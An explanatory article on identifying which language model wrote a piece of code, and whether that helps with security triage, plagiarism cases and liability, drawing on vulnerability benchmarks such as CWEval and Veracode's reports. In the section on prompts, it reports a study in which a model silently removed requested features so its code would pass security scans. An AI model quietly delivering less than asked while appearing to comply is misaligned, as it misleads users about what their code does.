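# Why the identity of the generating model matters for AI-written code: security flaws, academic integrity and accountability

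## What it means to say which model wrote a piece of code

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much of the world's software. A programmer describes what a program should do and the model returns code, which may run correctly and still let an intruder in. Researchers have proposed that people who deal with such code should find out which model wrote it, arguing that this would help them look for security flaws, settle plagiarism disputes and hold someone responsible when the code does harm. Deciding which model produced a piece of code is called model attribution.

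Suppose a student builds an appointment site for a small clinic as a final-year project, and the clinic starts using it. Weeks later, someone notices a security flaw in one function, which pastes whatever name a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a database command instead of a name can read every patient's appointments. The security engineer the clinic hires asks who wrote the function, because the same author may have left the same flaw elsewhere. The lecturer who marked the project asks because they suspect the student broke the rules of the course, and the clinic's lawyer asks because they want to know who should pay.

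A lecturer, an engineer and a lawyer may all ask what wrote a piece of code, but each wants to know something different. If the course bans AI outright, the lecturer only needs to know that a machine wrote it. The engineer can do very little with that answer. The lawyer may care less about the machine than about the person who accepted its output and put it online.

### The levels of identity

*I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) divides authorship analysis into five tasks: identifying a human author, inferring an author's traits, distinguishing human work from an LLM's, detecting work that a human and an LLM produced together, and identifying the LLM. This is a researcher's division, based on the type of classifier. For someone with a decision to make, it helps to divide the question into six parts instead.

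*Human or AI?* Answering this is detection. It says nothing about which AI.

A model family is a developer's line of related models, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen. *AICD Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting AI-generated code, treats identifying the family as a separate task from identifying the individual model, and as one that scales better. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as "model-level" attribution, but the method can only choose among DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT, which are families or products.

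A version is one dated release within a model family. Even closely related versions can have different coding habits. Bisztray and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, for a C program that prints a single sentence. Both programs contained the same instructions, but only GPT-4o added comments explaining them. The researchers suspect that the later stages of the two models' training diverged. Anyone who hopes to exploit a model's habits therefore needs to know the version, because a habit of one release may be gone in the next.

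Saying which model wrote a piece of code can mean naming the coding agent, a tool such as Claude Code or GitHub Copilot that lets a model read, edit and save code in a repository. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained a classifier to tell five agents apart by their pull requests, the bundles of changes that a contributor asks a project to accept. The most useful clues were in the messages attached to the changes. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), found that nearly all of the signal comes from these messages and the descriptions of the pull requests, and hardly any from the code itself. These clues can help the clinic's engineer, who has the repository's whole history, but not a lecturer who has only a file of code.

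*Whose account?* Every change in a repository arrives under somebody's login, and it is tempting to read the login as the author.

The same model writes different code for different prompts. Guo and colleagues gave each model every programming task under two sets of instructions, one forbidding comments and the other requiring them, and got two visibly different styles from each model. Mentioning security in a prompt may also change the code, and the person who wrote the prompt chose its wording.

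### Why the answers come apart

The student might have written the clinic's function with Claude Code, using models on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, part of the agent's documentation, describes a setting called "opusplan", under which an Opus model plans the work and a Sonnet model then writes the code. In November 2026, "opus" on Bedrock meant Opus 5.5 and "sonnet" meant Sonnet 4.5. With the same setting on Anthropic's own service, Sonnet 5.5 would have written the code. So a student who truthfully reports using "Claude Code with opusplan" identifies the agent and the model family but not the version.

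Nor does the choice of a model always hold for a whole session. Anthropic runs safety classifiers alongside its newer models, and these most often flag material on cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, Claude Code by default runs it again on the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays there until the user switches back. The contents of a repository can be enough to set this off. Code that deals with security, which is the code an engineer most wants to trace, may thus be more likely than the rest to come from a model that the developer did not pick. (Claude Code does show a notice when it switches, so an attentive user would know.)

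Suppose the student then edits the result by hand, renaming some variables, deleting the comments and rewriting the database command because it returned the wrong dates. The student submits everything under a personal account. Opus 5.5 planned the function, Sonnet 4.5 wrote most of it, and the student wrote the database command that contains the security flaw. Attributing the function to Sonnet 4.5 would be correct, but an engineer who relied on that attribution would look for the source of the flaw in the wrong place.

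With other agents, even the model family is uncertain. GitHub (2026) announced in April that Copilot's command-line tool could choose a model automatically from a changing list, which then included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, the choice depends on which models are available and, in some settings, on how hard the task is. Users can see which model gave each response, so the information exists when the code is written, even if nobody records it.

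The account that submitted the code is also a poor guide to which model wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that some agents work under generic bot accounts and others under their user's login. Agents that work under a user's login often leave a commit trailer, a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" at the end of the message that accompanies a saved change, or commit. Searching for these trailers helps, but one agent sometimes quotes another's. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb examined 6,618 pull requests labeled as human in a widely used dataset and found explicit signs of AI involvement in 334 (5%). The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out AI use that wasn't disclosed. Eleven pull requests by the agent Cursor also carried a Claude Code trailer, presumably because somebody had used both.

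### How people name and find flaws

Security engineers use two numbered lists that outsiders easily confuse. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of weakness. The hole in the clinic's site is an instance of CWE-89, SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up as part of a database command. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists particular published vulnerabilities in particular products. If thousands of clinics used the same booking software, the hole might receive its own CVE number, with CWE-89 given as its type. The claim that a model tends to write injection flaws is about a CWE. Someone who says that a model wrote the flaw behind a certain break-in may be making a claim about a CVE, and the evidence has to come from that product's history.

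Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker run by researchers at Georgia Tech, gathers this kind of historical evidence. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, explains why in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*: "We need a feedback loop". The tracker starts from CVEs and similar advisories, finds the commit that fixed each flaw, and works back to the commit that introduced it. It then checks that earlier commit for marks left by any of 40 AI coding tools, and an LLM judges whether the commit caused the flaw. This identifies a tool, such as Cursor or Claude Code, which in the terms above is an agent and not a model version. The tracker misses tools that leave no marks.

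Engineers have two main methods for finding flaws that nobody has published yet. Static analysis searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. It might flag every database command that a program assembles by joining pieces of text. It can cover a whole repository quickly, but it also flags harmless code and misses flaws that fit none of its patterns. Dynamic security tests run the program and attack it. A tester would type part of a database command into the name field of the clinic's form and see whether other patients' appointments came back. If they do, the test has proved that the flaw exists, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

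Neither method requires knowing who wrote the code. An engineer can always scan everything, so knowing which model wrote the code is useful only if it improves on that.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

All three people in the clinic's case have to reason from uncertain evidence, and basic probability theory shows how knowing a model's name can help them. The base rate of something is how common it is in the group being examined, before anyone applies a test, so it depends heavily on the group. Guo and colleagues built their dataset so that each of four sources contributed about a quarter of the code. Among the 33,580 pull requests by AI agents that Ghaleb studied, OpenAI Codex accounted for 64.9% and Claude Code for 1.4%. Before any test, a guess of "Claude" therefore has a very different chance of being right in the two collections.

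The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if the rival is true)

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless for choosing between the two. To combine it with the base rate, one works in odds, which set the chance that a claim is true against the chance that it is false; a probability of *p* gives odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem, is then

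posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are those before the evidence came in (in the simplest case they come from the base rate) and the posterior odds are those after it.

The engineer needs this rule twice, because the style of the code is evidence about which model wrote it, and the model is evidence about which flaws the code contains. The inference is unreliable if the evidence at either step is weak. Even if a classifier always identified the model correctly, the result would not help the engineer predict injection flaws if every model wrote them equally often, since the likelihood ratio at the second step would be 1. The ratio must also account for what the engineer already knows. For example, the engineer already knows that code that uses a database is prone to database flaws, so the model's identity is useful only if it adds information beyond that.

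### Where the proposal came from

The case for identifying the model goes back to a June 2025 study by Bisztray and colleagues. They compare model attribution to tracing a photograph to the camera that took it, and say it would benefit accountability, academic integrity and code security. To test whether attribution is feasible, they collected 32,000 C programs from eight models and trained classifiers to identify the source, with better than 95% accuracy among five candidates. In March 2026 Guo and colleagues offered a more practical list of uses: vulnerability triage (deciding which code to examine first and which flaws to look for), incident investigation and software licence audits. They also measured how often a classifier identifies the right model. Neither group tested whether knowing the model helps anyone find a flaw, decide a misconduct case or assign blame.

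Naming the version of a model that wrote a piece of code is more like naming the make of a camera than identifying the individual camera. Small physical defects leave traces in a camera's pictures, and those traces can point to one device, which usually has one owner. A great many people use the same version of a model at the same time, so the lecturer and the lawyer both still need to identify a person. A programmer can also ask a model to leave out its comments, or delete them afterwards, whereas a photographer has no such control over the traces left by a scratched lens. Bisztray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifiers against deliberate disguise, or against code from models outside the list of candidates.

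The proposal needs more than accurate attribution. Each proposed use also depends on whether the engineer, lecturer or lawyer would act differently if they knew which model wrote the code.

In February 2026 Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service, began to value a token worth roughly $2,200 at about $1.12. Borrowers who had pledged the token as collateral lost most or all of it, and the service was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traced the error to a pull request that a human contributor had submitted with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The account and the model version were both on record, so nobody needed a classifier to identify them. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) treats the loss as an AI incident because an AI system had co-authored the code, a reason that would apply equally to any other model.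 Mikko Ohtamaa of the firm Trading Strategy, whom Protos quotes, pointed out that automated tests catch such errors whether a human or an AI makes them, and that Moonwell had no test of whether a price was reasonable. That test would have been the same whichever model had written the line. Knowing the model could have changed what Moonwell did next only if someone had also known that Opus 4.6 gets prices wrong more often than other models do, which would have given its engineers a reason to reread everything else that version had written.

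## How often AI-written code is insecure, and how far that depends on the model

The more models differ in the security flaws they produce, the more an engineer can learn from knowing which model wrote the code. Published overall rates of insecure AI-written code range from about 10% to more than 70%, but differences between models account for only part of that range. Much of the rest comes from differences in the tasks, programming languages and counting methods.

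### Early results

In an early experiment, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete partly written C and Python programs. They chose situations that invite one of the weaknesses on MITRE's CWE list of the 25 most dangerous. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) reports that about 40% of the results contained at least one vulnerability. Copilot's everyday output may have been better, because these tasks were easy to get wrong. The experiment also tested only one tool, so it could not show whether the choice of model matters.

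Tihanyi and colleagues compared nine models on a much larger scale. They collected 331,000 C programs and applied formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a program can misbehave in particular ways, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. At least 62.07% of the programs were vulnerable and the models differed only slightly, as de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues recount in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026).

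Bisztray, one of Tihanyi's co-authors, later led the study that proposed model attribution. The two studies are compatible because models with the same overall vulnerability rate can still produce different kinds of flaws. An engineer could then use the model's name to decide which flaws to look for, but not to judge how likely the code is to be insecure. However, *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) reports that Tihanyi's group also saw the same types of vulnerability recur across the models.

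Yan and colleagues found a much wider spread when they tested models on two sets of Python tasks. The rates of vulnerable code ran from 9.8% to 42.1%, according to the position paper *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026). Some of that range may reflect differences between the two sets of tasks, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that all models are about equally insecure.

### Testing for working code and secure code together

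A program that does nothing has no security holes, so a model could do well on a test of security alone by writing useless code. CWEval, a set of programming tasks for testing models, avoids this by giving every program both a functional test, which checks whether it does its job, and a security test, which runs it on an input that would exploit a particular weakness.

In October 2026 de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to compare 32 models from seven families. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish theirs. For each family the researchers tested three successive flagship releases, along with any smaller or cheaper "compact" models released with them. The 119 tasks cover 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. In each task the model completes a source file that already contains the name of a function, a comment describing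 what it should do and the libraries it may use. Every task involves something risky, but the prompts never mention security. Each model attempted every task 100 times, which gave 380,800 programs in total.

CWEval produces two scores. *func@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task works, and *func-sec@k* is the chance that at least one of them both works and is secure. If *p* out of *n* attempts at a task pass the functional test, and *b* pass both tests, the scores for that task are

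func@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the chance that all of the chosen attempts fail. A model's score is the average over all the tasks. Two further measures, which Cannavale and colleagues introduced in an earlier study, compare these results:

functionality-security gap = func@k − func-sec@k

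conditional vulnerability rate = (p − b) / p

The conditional vulnerability rate is the share of working programs that are insecure. To calculate it for a group of tasks, such as all those in C, one first adds up *p* and *b* over the group. Here, "working" means only that a program passed its functional test, and "secure" means only that it survived the attack that the test contains.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at one task. Eight work, and six of those eight are also secure. Its func@1 is 0.8 and its func-sec@1 is 0.6, so the gap is 0.2 and the conditional vulnerability rate is 2/8, or 0.25. Suppose a weaker model produces only four working programs in ten attempts, and two of them are secure. Its gap is also 0.2, but half of its working programs are insecure, so its conditional vulnerability rate is 0.5. This rate is closer to what the clinic's engineer wants to know, because code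 that doesn't work rarely stays in use for long.

The gap between func and func-sec also depends on the number of attempts. If the stronger model gets two tries, func@2 is 1 − 1/45, or 0.98, and func-sec@2 is 1 − 6/45, or 0.87. The gap falls to 0.11, although the model is the same. De Moura and colleagues report results for one attempt and for 50. The results for 50 attempts show whether a model can produce a secure solution at all, but the results for one attempt are the ones that apply to a developer who accepts the first program that works.

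### How much the newest models differ

With one attempt, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged among the newest flagships from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, slightly more than double. About 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so roughly 30% of its working programs were insecure. An engineer who learned that Sol had written some code would still need to review it, because about one program in eight would work but be insecure, at least on tasks like these.

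The following table shows, in percentage points, how the one-attempt gap changed across each family's flagships in de Moura and colleagues' study. A minus sign means the gap narrowed, and an asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Family | Newest flagship | First to middle release | First to newest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −6.5 | −2.7* |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | −20.5 | −17.5 |
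| Qwen | Qwen 3.5 | +0.5* | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | −1.1* | −9.4 |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | −1.4* | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code | +0.5* | −3.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M3 | +1.0* | −5.6 |

Across OpenAI's flagships, the gap fell from 0.30 for GPT-4o to 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop is about as large as the difference between the best and worst of the newest flagships from all seven families. An engineer therefore learns very little about how secure the code is likely to be from a classifier that can only identify the model as GPT.

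The results for compact models support this point, although being compact is only a weak warning sign. GPT-5.6 Luna, released the same day as Sol, had a gap about 6 points wider. DeepSeek V4 Flash produced working code nearly as often as its flagship, but less of it was secure, so a developer who checked only whether the programs worked would have seen little difference. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, however, had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the study's 22 comparisons between compact models and flagships, 13 showed no significant difference, and in eight of the other nine the compact model had the wider gap.

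The gap can also stay the same while a model family improves. Google's first flagship in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro, produced working code 69% of the time, against 94% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of programs that were both working and secure grew by about as much, so the gap barely moved. Google's flagships gained more on that measure than any other family's. Ranking models' safety by the gap therefore understates the improvement in a model that went from writing broken code to writing working code, some of it insecure.

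Cannavale and colleagues had tested GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same tasks, and concluded that models were getting smarter but not safer. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only family in their study with public weights. De Moura and colleagues found that the gap had narrowed by the newest release in all five of their open-weight families. They also measured a gap of 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, which was close to the 0.296 that Cannavale's group had measured for Llama 4 Scout. The earlier contrast therefore seems to have been specific to Llama rather than true of open models in general. The two studies agree well where they overlap, as on GPT, whose gap Cannavale's group saw fall from 0.360 to 0.144.

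Some of the improvement over time may not be real, because CWEval is older than most of the models and its tasks may have been in their training data. The researchers also compressed most of the open-weight models to fit them into memory. They cite evidence that compression does little harm to a model's ability to write working code, but that evidence doesn't show whether compression affects security.

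### Weaknesses that models share and weaknesses that divide them

Total rates don't show engineers which flaws to look for. De Moura and colleagues found that some weaknesses appear in code from almost every model, while others depend heavily on which model wrote it.

Log injection (CWE-117) is one of the flaws that the models share. Suppose the clinic's site writes a line to a log file each time a visitor enters a name. A visitor who types a name, a line break and a made-up entry can plant a false record in the log, perhaps one showing that a doctor signed in. Removing line breaks from the name prevents this, but nearly all working programs from every model family failed to do it. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) has a similar cause. The program copies a visitor's text, line breaks included, into the header that a web server sends ahead of a page, which lets the visitor control the rest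 of the response. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against this, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. No model was an exception for log injection, so an engineer should look for it in any code that writes logs, whichever model generated the code.

The results are very different for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which a visitor's text ends up in a web page as live code and runs in other people's browsers. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced no insecure programs on these tasks, and the newest flagships from DeepSeek (V4 Pro) and MiniMax had also improved sharply. Qwen's models stayed at the maximum rate of insecure programs, and Moonshot's got worse. On path traversal (CWE-22), where a user's input can reach files outside the intended folder, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro did well, while every other newest model left at least half of its working programs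 insecure. But on XPath injection (CWE-643), in which a visitor's text alters a query to an XML document, most working programs from DeepSeek and from Google's flagship were insecure, while OpenAI had solved the problem.

These contrasts are the best evidence in favour of identifying the model. An engineer who finds cross-site scripting in a program has some reason to suspect that Qwen wrote it rather than GPT-5.6 Sol, and one who knows that Qwen wrote a program has some reason to check it for cross-site scripting. The evidence is thin, though, because the 119 tasks average fewer than four per CWE, and several CWEs have only one or two. A model that always fails one task may have a general habit, or it may be failing because of something peculiar to that task. The researchers treat these results as observations about the benchmark, not as general claims about each weakness.

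The pattern also changes from one release to the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number grows too large for the space set aside for it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of this flaw among the newest models. Eval injection (CWE-95), where a program runs a user's text as code, had almost disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely. Qwen 3 Coder was Qwen's least secure flagship on six of the 16, but Qwen 3.5 recovered on all six. A table of each family's typical flaws would therefore go out of date with the next release.

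The researchers read through samples to explain one regression, and found that the newer models' code was less secure because it was more sophisticated. In a text-search task, code from older flagship models by Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek searched for the user's exact words. Code from the newest ones treated the words as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. Some patterns take an enormous amount of time to match, so an attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text can tie up the machine (CWE-400). All three companies' models acquired this flaw in the same way, so finding it would do little to identify which of them wrote the code.

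### The language, the library and the prompt

An engineer can usually see what language a program is in and which libraries it uses without knowing who or what wrote it. For some weaknesses, such as faulty checking of digital signatures (CWE-347), the language and libraries are more useful to know than the model. When de Moura and colleagues pooled the results of all 32 models, 73% of working Go programs and 71% of working C programs had this flaw, compared with 4% of working Python programs. The insecure programs checked a login token with the right key but accepted any HMAC signing algorithm. Python's library won't decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm, so nearly every Python program named one.

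The order can reverse, as it did on tasks that involve loading untrusted data (CWE-502), where 80% of working Python programs were insecure and no working JavaScript programs were. The Python prompts imported an unsafe loader for YAML, a format common in configuration files, and most of the programs used it. About one in five called the library's safe function instead, and these were always secure. The JavaScript loader is safe by default. In both examples, the library designers influenced the result more than the model developers did.

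C was the most vulnerable language for 27 of the 32 models, partly because C programmers have to write for themselves what Python and Go programmers can get from a single call. One example is the step that makes a visitor's text harmless before it goes into a web page. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never omitted that step in Go or Python, but omitted it in all of its working C programs. The model's name without the language would therefore be a poor guide to whether a page is open to cross-site scripting. Averaging over all the weaknesses hides differences that run in opposite directions. Cannavale's group relied on the overall gap when it concluded that language matters little, because that gap developed in much the same way in all five languages.

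Models sometimes choose different library functions for the same job. Morkonda and colleagues asked seven tools for a function that sends an image to a visitor's browser. Gemini's version opened whatever file name the visitor supplied, so a visitor could have retrieved the server's list of user accounts. IBM's watsonx used a library function that can't open files outside the image folder. The flaw depended on the model here, but an engineer would find it by looking at the function call.

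The person who writes the prompt also affects how secure the code is, though simply asking for secure code seems to help little. Ilya Kabanov tested four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in a study that the security company Checkmarx paid for. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that between 24% and 36% of their answers were both working and secure. An instruction to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on tasks set in real repositories. Requiring the model to list the likely threats before coding raised the share to between 43% and 49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The four models were 12 points apart, while the two extra steps together added about 20. Checkmarx sells software security products and so benefits from findings that AI-written code is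 insecure, although it says that it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions.

A prompt can also change the kind of flaw without making flaws rarer. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) gave 424 Python tasks to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, with five different sets of instructions. With stronger security instructions, high-severity findings in GPT-4o's code fell from 20.8% to 13.6%, but low-severity ones rose from 32% to 43.5%. Sometimes the model silently removed an unsafe feature that the task had asked for, so the code would pass a security scan but might not satisfy the user. Kahn and Hastings report a more encouraging result from Bruni and colleagues, who cut vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56% by adding a short security-minded opening to the prompt. Both groups tested GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't explain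 the disagreement.

### Evidence that the choice of model hardly matters

Kahn and Hastings studied scripts that an office worker might request. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three Python programs each: one to collect prices from a website, one to send emails from a list, and one to sort files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and found 45 flaws, which fell into 17 types after duplicates were removed. Thirteen of these types appeared in ChatGPT's code, 14 in Copilot's and 12 in Gemini's. The severity-weighted totals differed by less than 10%. The researchers conclude that the risk comes from the type of task rather than the model.

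Their method could hardly have produced a different count. The instructions limited Claude Code to five flaws per script, and nine scripts with five flaws each make 45. Each assistant's code therefore contributed exactly 15 findings, even if it contained many more flaws. There was also only one script per assistant for each task, and nobody checked the findings by hand. The overlap in the types of flaw is more informative. All three email programs let an attacker inject instructions through the mailing list, and all three file sorters could move files to places they shouldn't. This suggests that particular tasks tend to produce particular flaws, but it doesn't show that the models are equally secure.

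Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, gives the opposite answer in its *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026), saying that the choice of model matters. The company has tested more than 100 models on a fixed set of tasks. According to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the set has 80 tasks in four programming languages and covers four types of weakness, and Veracode checks the results with its own static scanner. As in CWEval, the prompts don't ask for secure code.

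*LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (Veracode, 2026) reports that code from the average model passed 56% of the time in July 2026. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, Qwen3.7-max scored lowest at 50%, and six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. With 80 tasks, a gap of three percentage points is only two or three tasks, so the order of those six means very little. Models made for coding did no better than general ones (51% against 52%), and large models scored only two points higher than small ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others.

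By late October the average had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest score, 73%. Veracode (2026) called this a record, up from a previous high of 68%. But a year earlier Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on what it described as the same standardised set of 80 tasks, so by those figures the record rose by one percentage point.

The average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, found that in the October figures the 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the four types of weakness average only 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. Different weights might explain the mismatch, but Veracode doesn't give them. The July edition covered 11 models and the October edition 18, so part of the rise may come from a change in which models were tested.

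Vonk's figures also allow a rough comparison of the effects of model, language and type of weakness. In October, the best model's pass rate was 73% and the worst's was 44%, a gap of 29 points. The gap between languages was 33 points, from 31% for Java to 64% for the best of the others. The gap between types of weakness was about 75 points, from 12.6% for log injection to 87.4% for weak cryptography. So in these tests the model matters about as much as the language, and both matter much less than what the code is doing, which is usually clear from the code itself.

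Veracode has a commercial reason to stress how much code fails and to conclude, as it did in October, that a middling model with a scanner beats a top model without one. That is no reason to dismiss its figures. On log injection, they agree closely with those of de Moura and colleagues, who had no product to sell and ran the programs instead of scanning them.

### Why different tests give different rates

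The testing method can change the result more than the choice of model does. When researchers tested code that GitHub Copilot wrote for a set of tasks called SecurityEval, the static analysis tool CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18.46% of the samples. Examining the same samples by hand, the researchers found it in 73.84%. De Moura and colleagues cite this as a warning about static analysis. Someone comparing a scanner's figure for one model with a human reviewer's figure for another could see a fourfold difference between two equally insecure models.

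Morkonda and colleagues ran into the same limitation. CodeQL's rules found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses they were studying, so they used GPT-4o to look for those six. GPT-4o was also one of the seven tools under test, so it was checking some of its own code.

False alarms raise the rate of insecure code found by a static tool, while a dynamic test finds a lower rate because it misses flaws that its attacks don't cover. This may partly explain why OpenAI's newest flagship produced no insecure programs on CWEval's cross-site scripting tasks, while models in Veracode's October test had an average pass rate of only 18% on the same weakness. The tasks and some of the languages also differed.

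Vulnerability rates also depend on which programs are counted. CWEval's conditional vulnerability rate counts only working programs. Veracode reports whether code compiles, which is a much weaker test than whether it works. Refusals also affect which programs are counted. With the plainest instructions, GPT-4o failed to produce valid code on 338 of the 424 tasks that Urmi and colleagues set, and better instructions reduced this to between 37 and 52. Comparing the flaws under plain and better instructions is therefore partly a comparison of 86 programs with nearly 400, and the 86 may have come from the easier tasks.

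A test that misses the same share of flaws in every model's code will report rates that are too low, but it can still rank the models correctly. According to Kahn and Hastings, Siddiq and colleagues found that static tools detected fewer vulnerabilities than manual review, but that relative differences stayed in proportion. The ranking may be wrong when models have different kinds of flaws. For example, a scanner that detects cross-site scripting well but XPath injection poorly would bias the comparison towards DeepSeek over Qwen, regardless of their overall security.

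### Flaws in code that people actually use

Laboratory tests examine a model's unedited output, but in real projects people choose the task, reject some answers and edit others. De Moura and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues also found security weaknesses in Copilot-generated code from public GitHub projects. Such studies confirm that some flaws remain in the code people keep. But they can include only code that somebody has labelled as AI-written, and people who label such code may differ from those who don't.

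It is also unclear how much worse the code is than what people would have written themselves. Morkonda and colleagues summarise three studies that disagree. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code. Sandoval and colleagues found no significant difference in a C programming exercise, and Asare and colleagues found that models did about as well as human developers. All three studies are about older models, but they matter because a high rate of flaws in AI-written code doesn't by itself show that AI made the code worse.

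Vibe Security Radar, the Georgia Tech tracker, makes it possible to count CVEs by AI tool. Those counts alone don't show which tool is most dangerous, because they don't account for how much code each tool produced.

Suppose a tracker links 30 CVEs to a coding agent that made a million commits and 10 to another that made a hundred thousand. Their rates are 3 and 10 CVEs per 100,000 commits, so the agent with fewer CVEs has the worse record. Real differences in use can be far larger. In Ghaleb's collection, OpenAI Codex had made about 46 times as many pull requests as Claude Code, so if both introduced flaws at the same rate, Codex would have about 46 times as many CVEs. The order might reverse in a collection where Claude Code was more popular, and neither result would show which agent writes more secure code.

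Dividing each agent's CVE count by its number of commits would help, but not enough. An agent that always signs its commits will have more CVEs attributed to it than one that leaves no trace, because the tracker can identify its work. People also use agents for different tasks. An agent often used to build login systems has more chances to introduce a serious flaw than one used mostly to correct documentation. Widely used projects attract more security researchers, who find and publish more flaws, and there has been more time to find flaws in older commits. A fair comparison would need commits of similar kinds, in similar projects, from the same months and under similar scrutiny, and it would still rank agents rather than models.

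## Using the model's identity to look for security flaws

Suppose the clinic's engineer knows for certain which version of which model wrote the code. Knowing this is useful only if it helps the engineer find flaws that a scanner would miss, or find the same flaws with less work. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea. They describe their method as an attack on AI-written web applications, but a defender could use it too.

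### The Feature-Security Table

A model that writes hundreds of login pages will tend to write them in similar ways, and may repeat the same mistake in many of them. Someone who knows these patterns could look at a site's public pages and guess what is wrong with the code behind them. The Feature-Security Table (FSTab) is a list of such guesses for one model.

To build one, an engineer asks the model for a few dozen sample applications and runs static scanners over the results. A program then links each finding to a feature that a visitor can see, using clues such as the names of functions near the flagged line. Kordonsky and colleagues use a fixed list of 59 features, among them logging in, uploading a file and submitting a payment. The program counts how often each scanner rule turns up with each feature, and converts the counts into probabilities:

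P̂(r | f) = (C(f, r) + α) / (C(f) + α|R|)

Here C(f, r) is the number of times that rule *r* fired in the code for feature *f*, C(f) is the total number of findings for that feature, and |R| is the number of rules. The researchers set α to 0.5, which adds half a finding to every count so that a flaw missing by chance from a small sample doesn't get a probability of zero.

The following table applies the formula to invented counts for a site like the clinic's, with four rules and 18 findings per feature. Each cell gives the count, then the smoothed probability in brackets.

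| Feature | SQL injection | Path traversal | Missing rate limit | Debug mode left on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | 2 (0.125) | 0 (0.025) | 12 (0.625) | 4 (0.225) |
| Search appointments | 11 (0.575) | 0 (0.025) | 5 (0.275) | 2 (0.125) |
| Download a letter | 1 (0.075) | 13 (0.675) | 3 (0.175) | 1 (0.075) |
| All features | 14 (0.259) | 13 (0.241) | 20 (0.366) | 7 (0.134) |

For SQL injection in the search feature, the sum is (11 + 0.5) / (18 + 2) = 0.575. Ranking flaws by these probabilities alone would favour missing rate limits, which let a visitor try thousands of passwords in a row, because they are the most common finding overall. FSTab therefore compares each probability with the rule's overall frequency, and marks a rule down if it is already on the lists for other features:

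score = log(P̂(r | f) / P̂(r)) − log(1 + λU(r))

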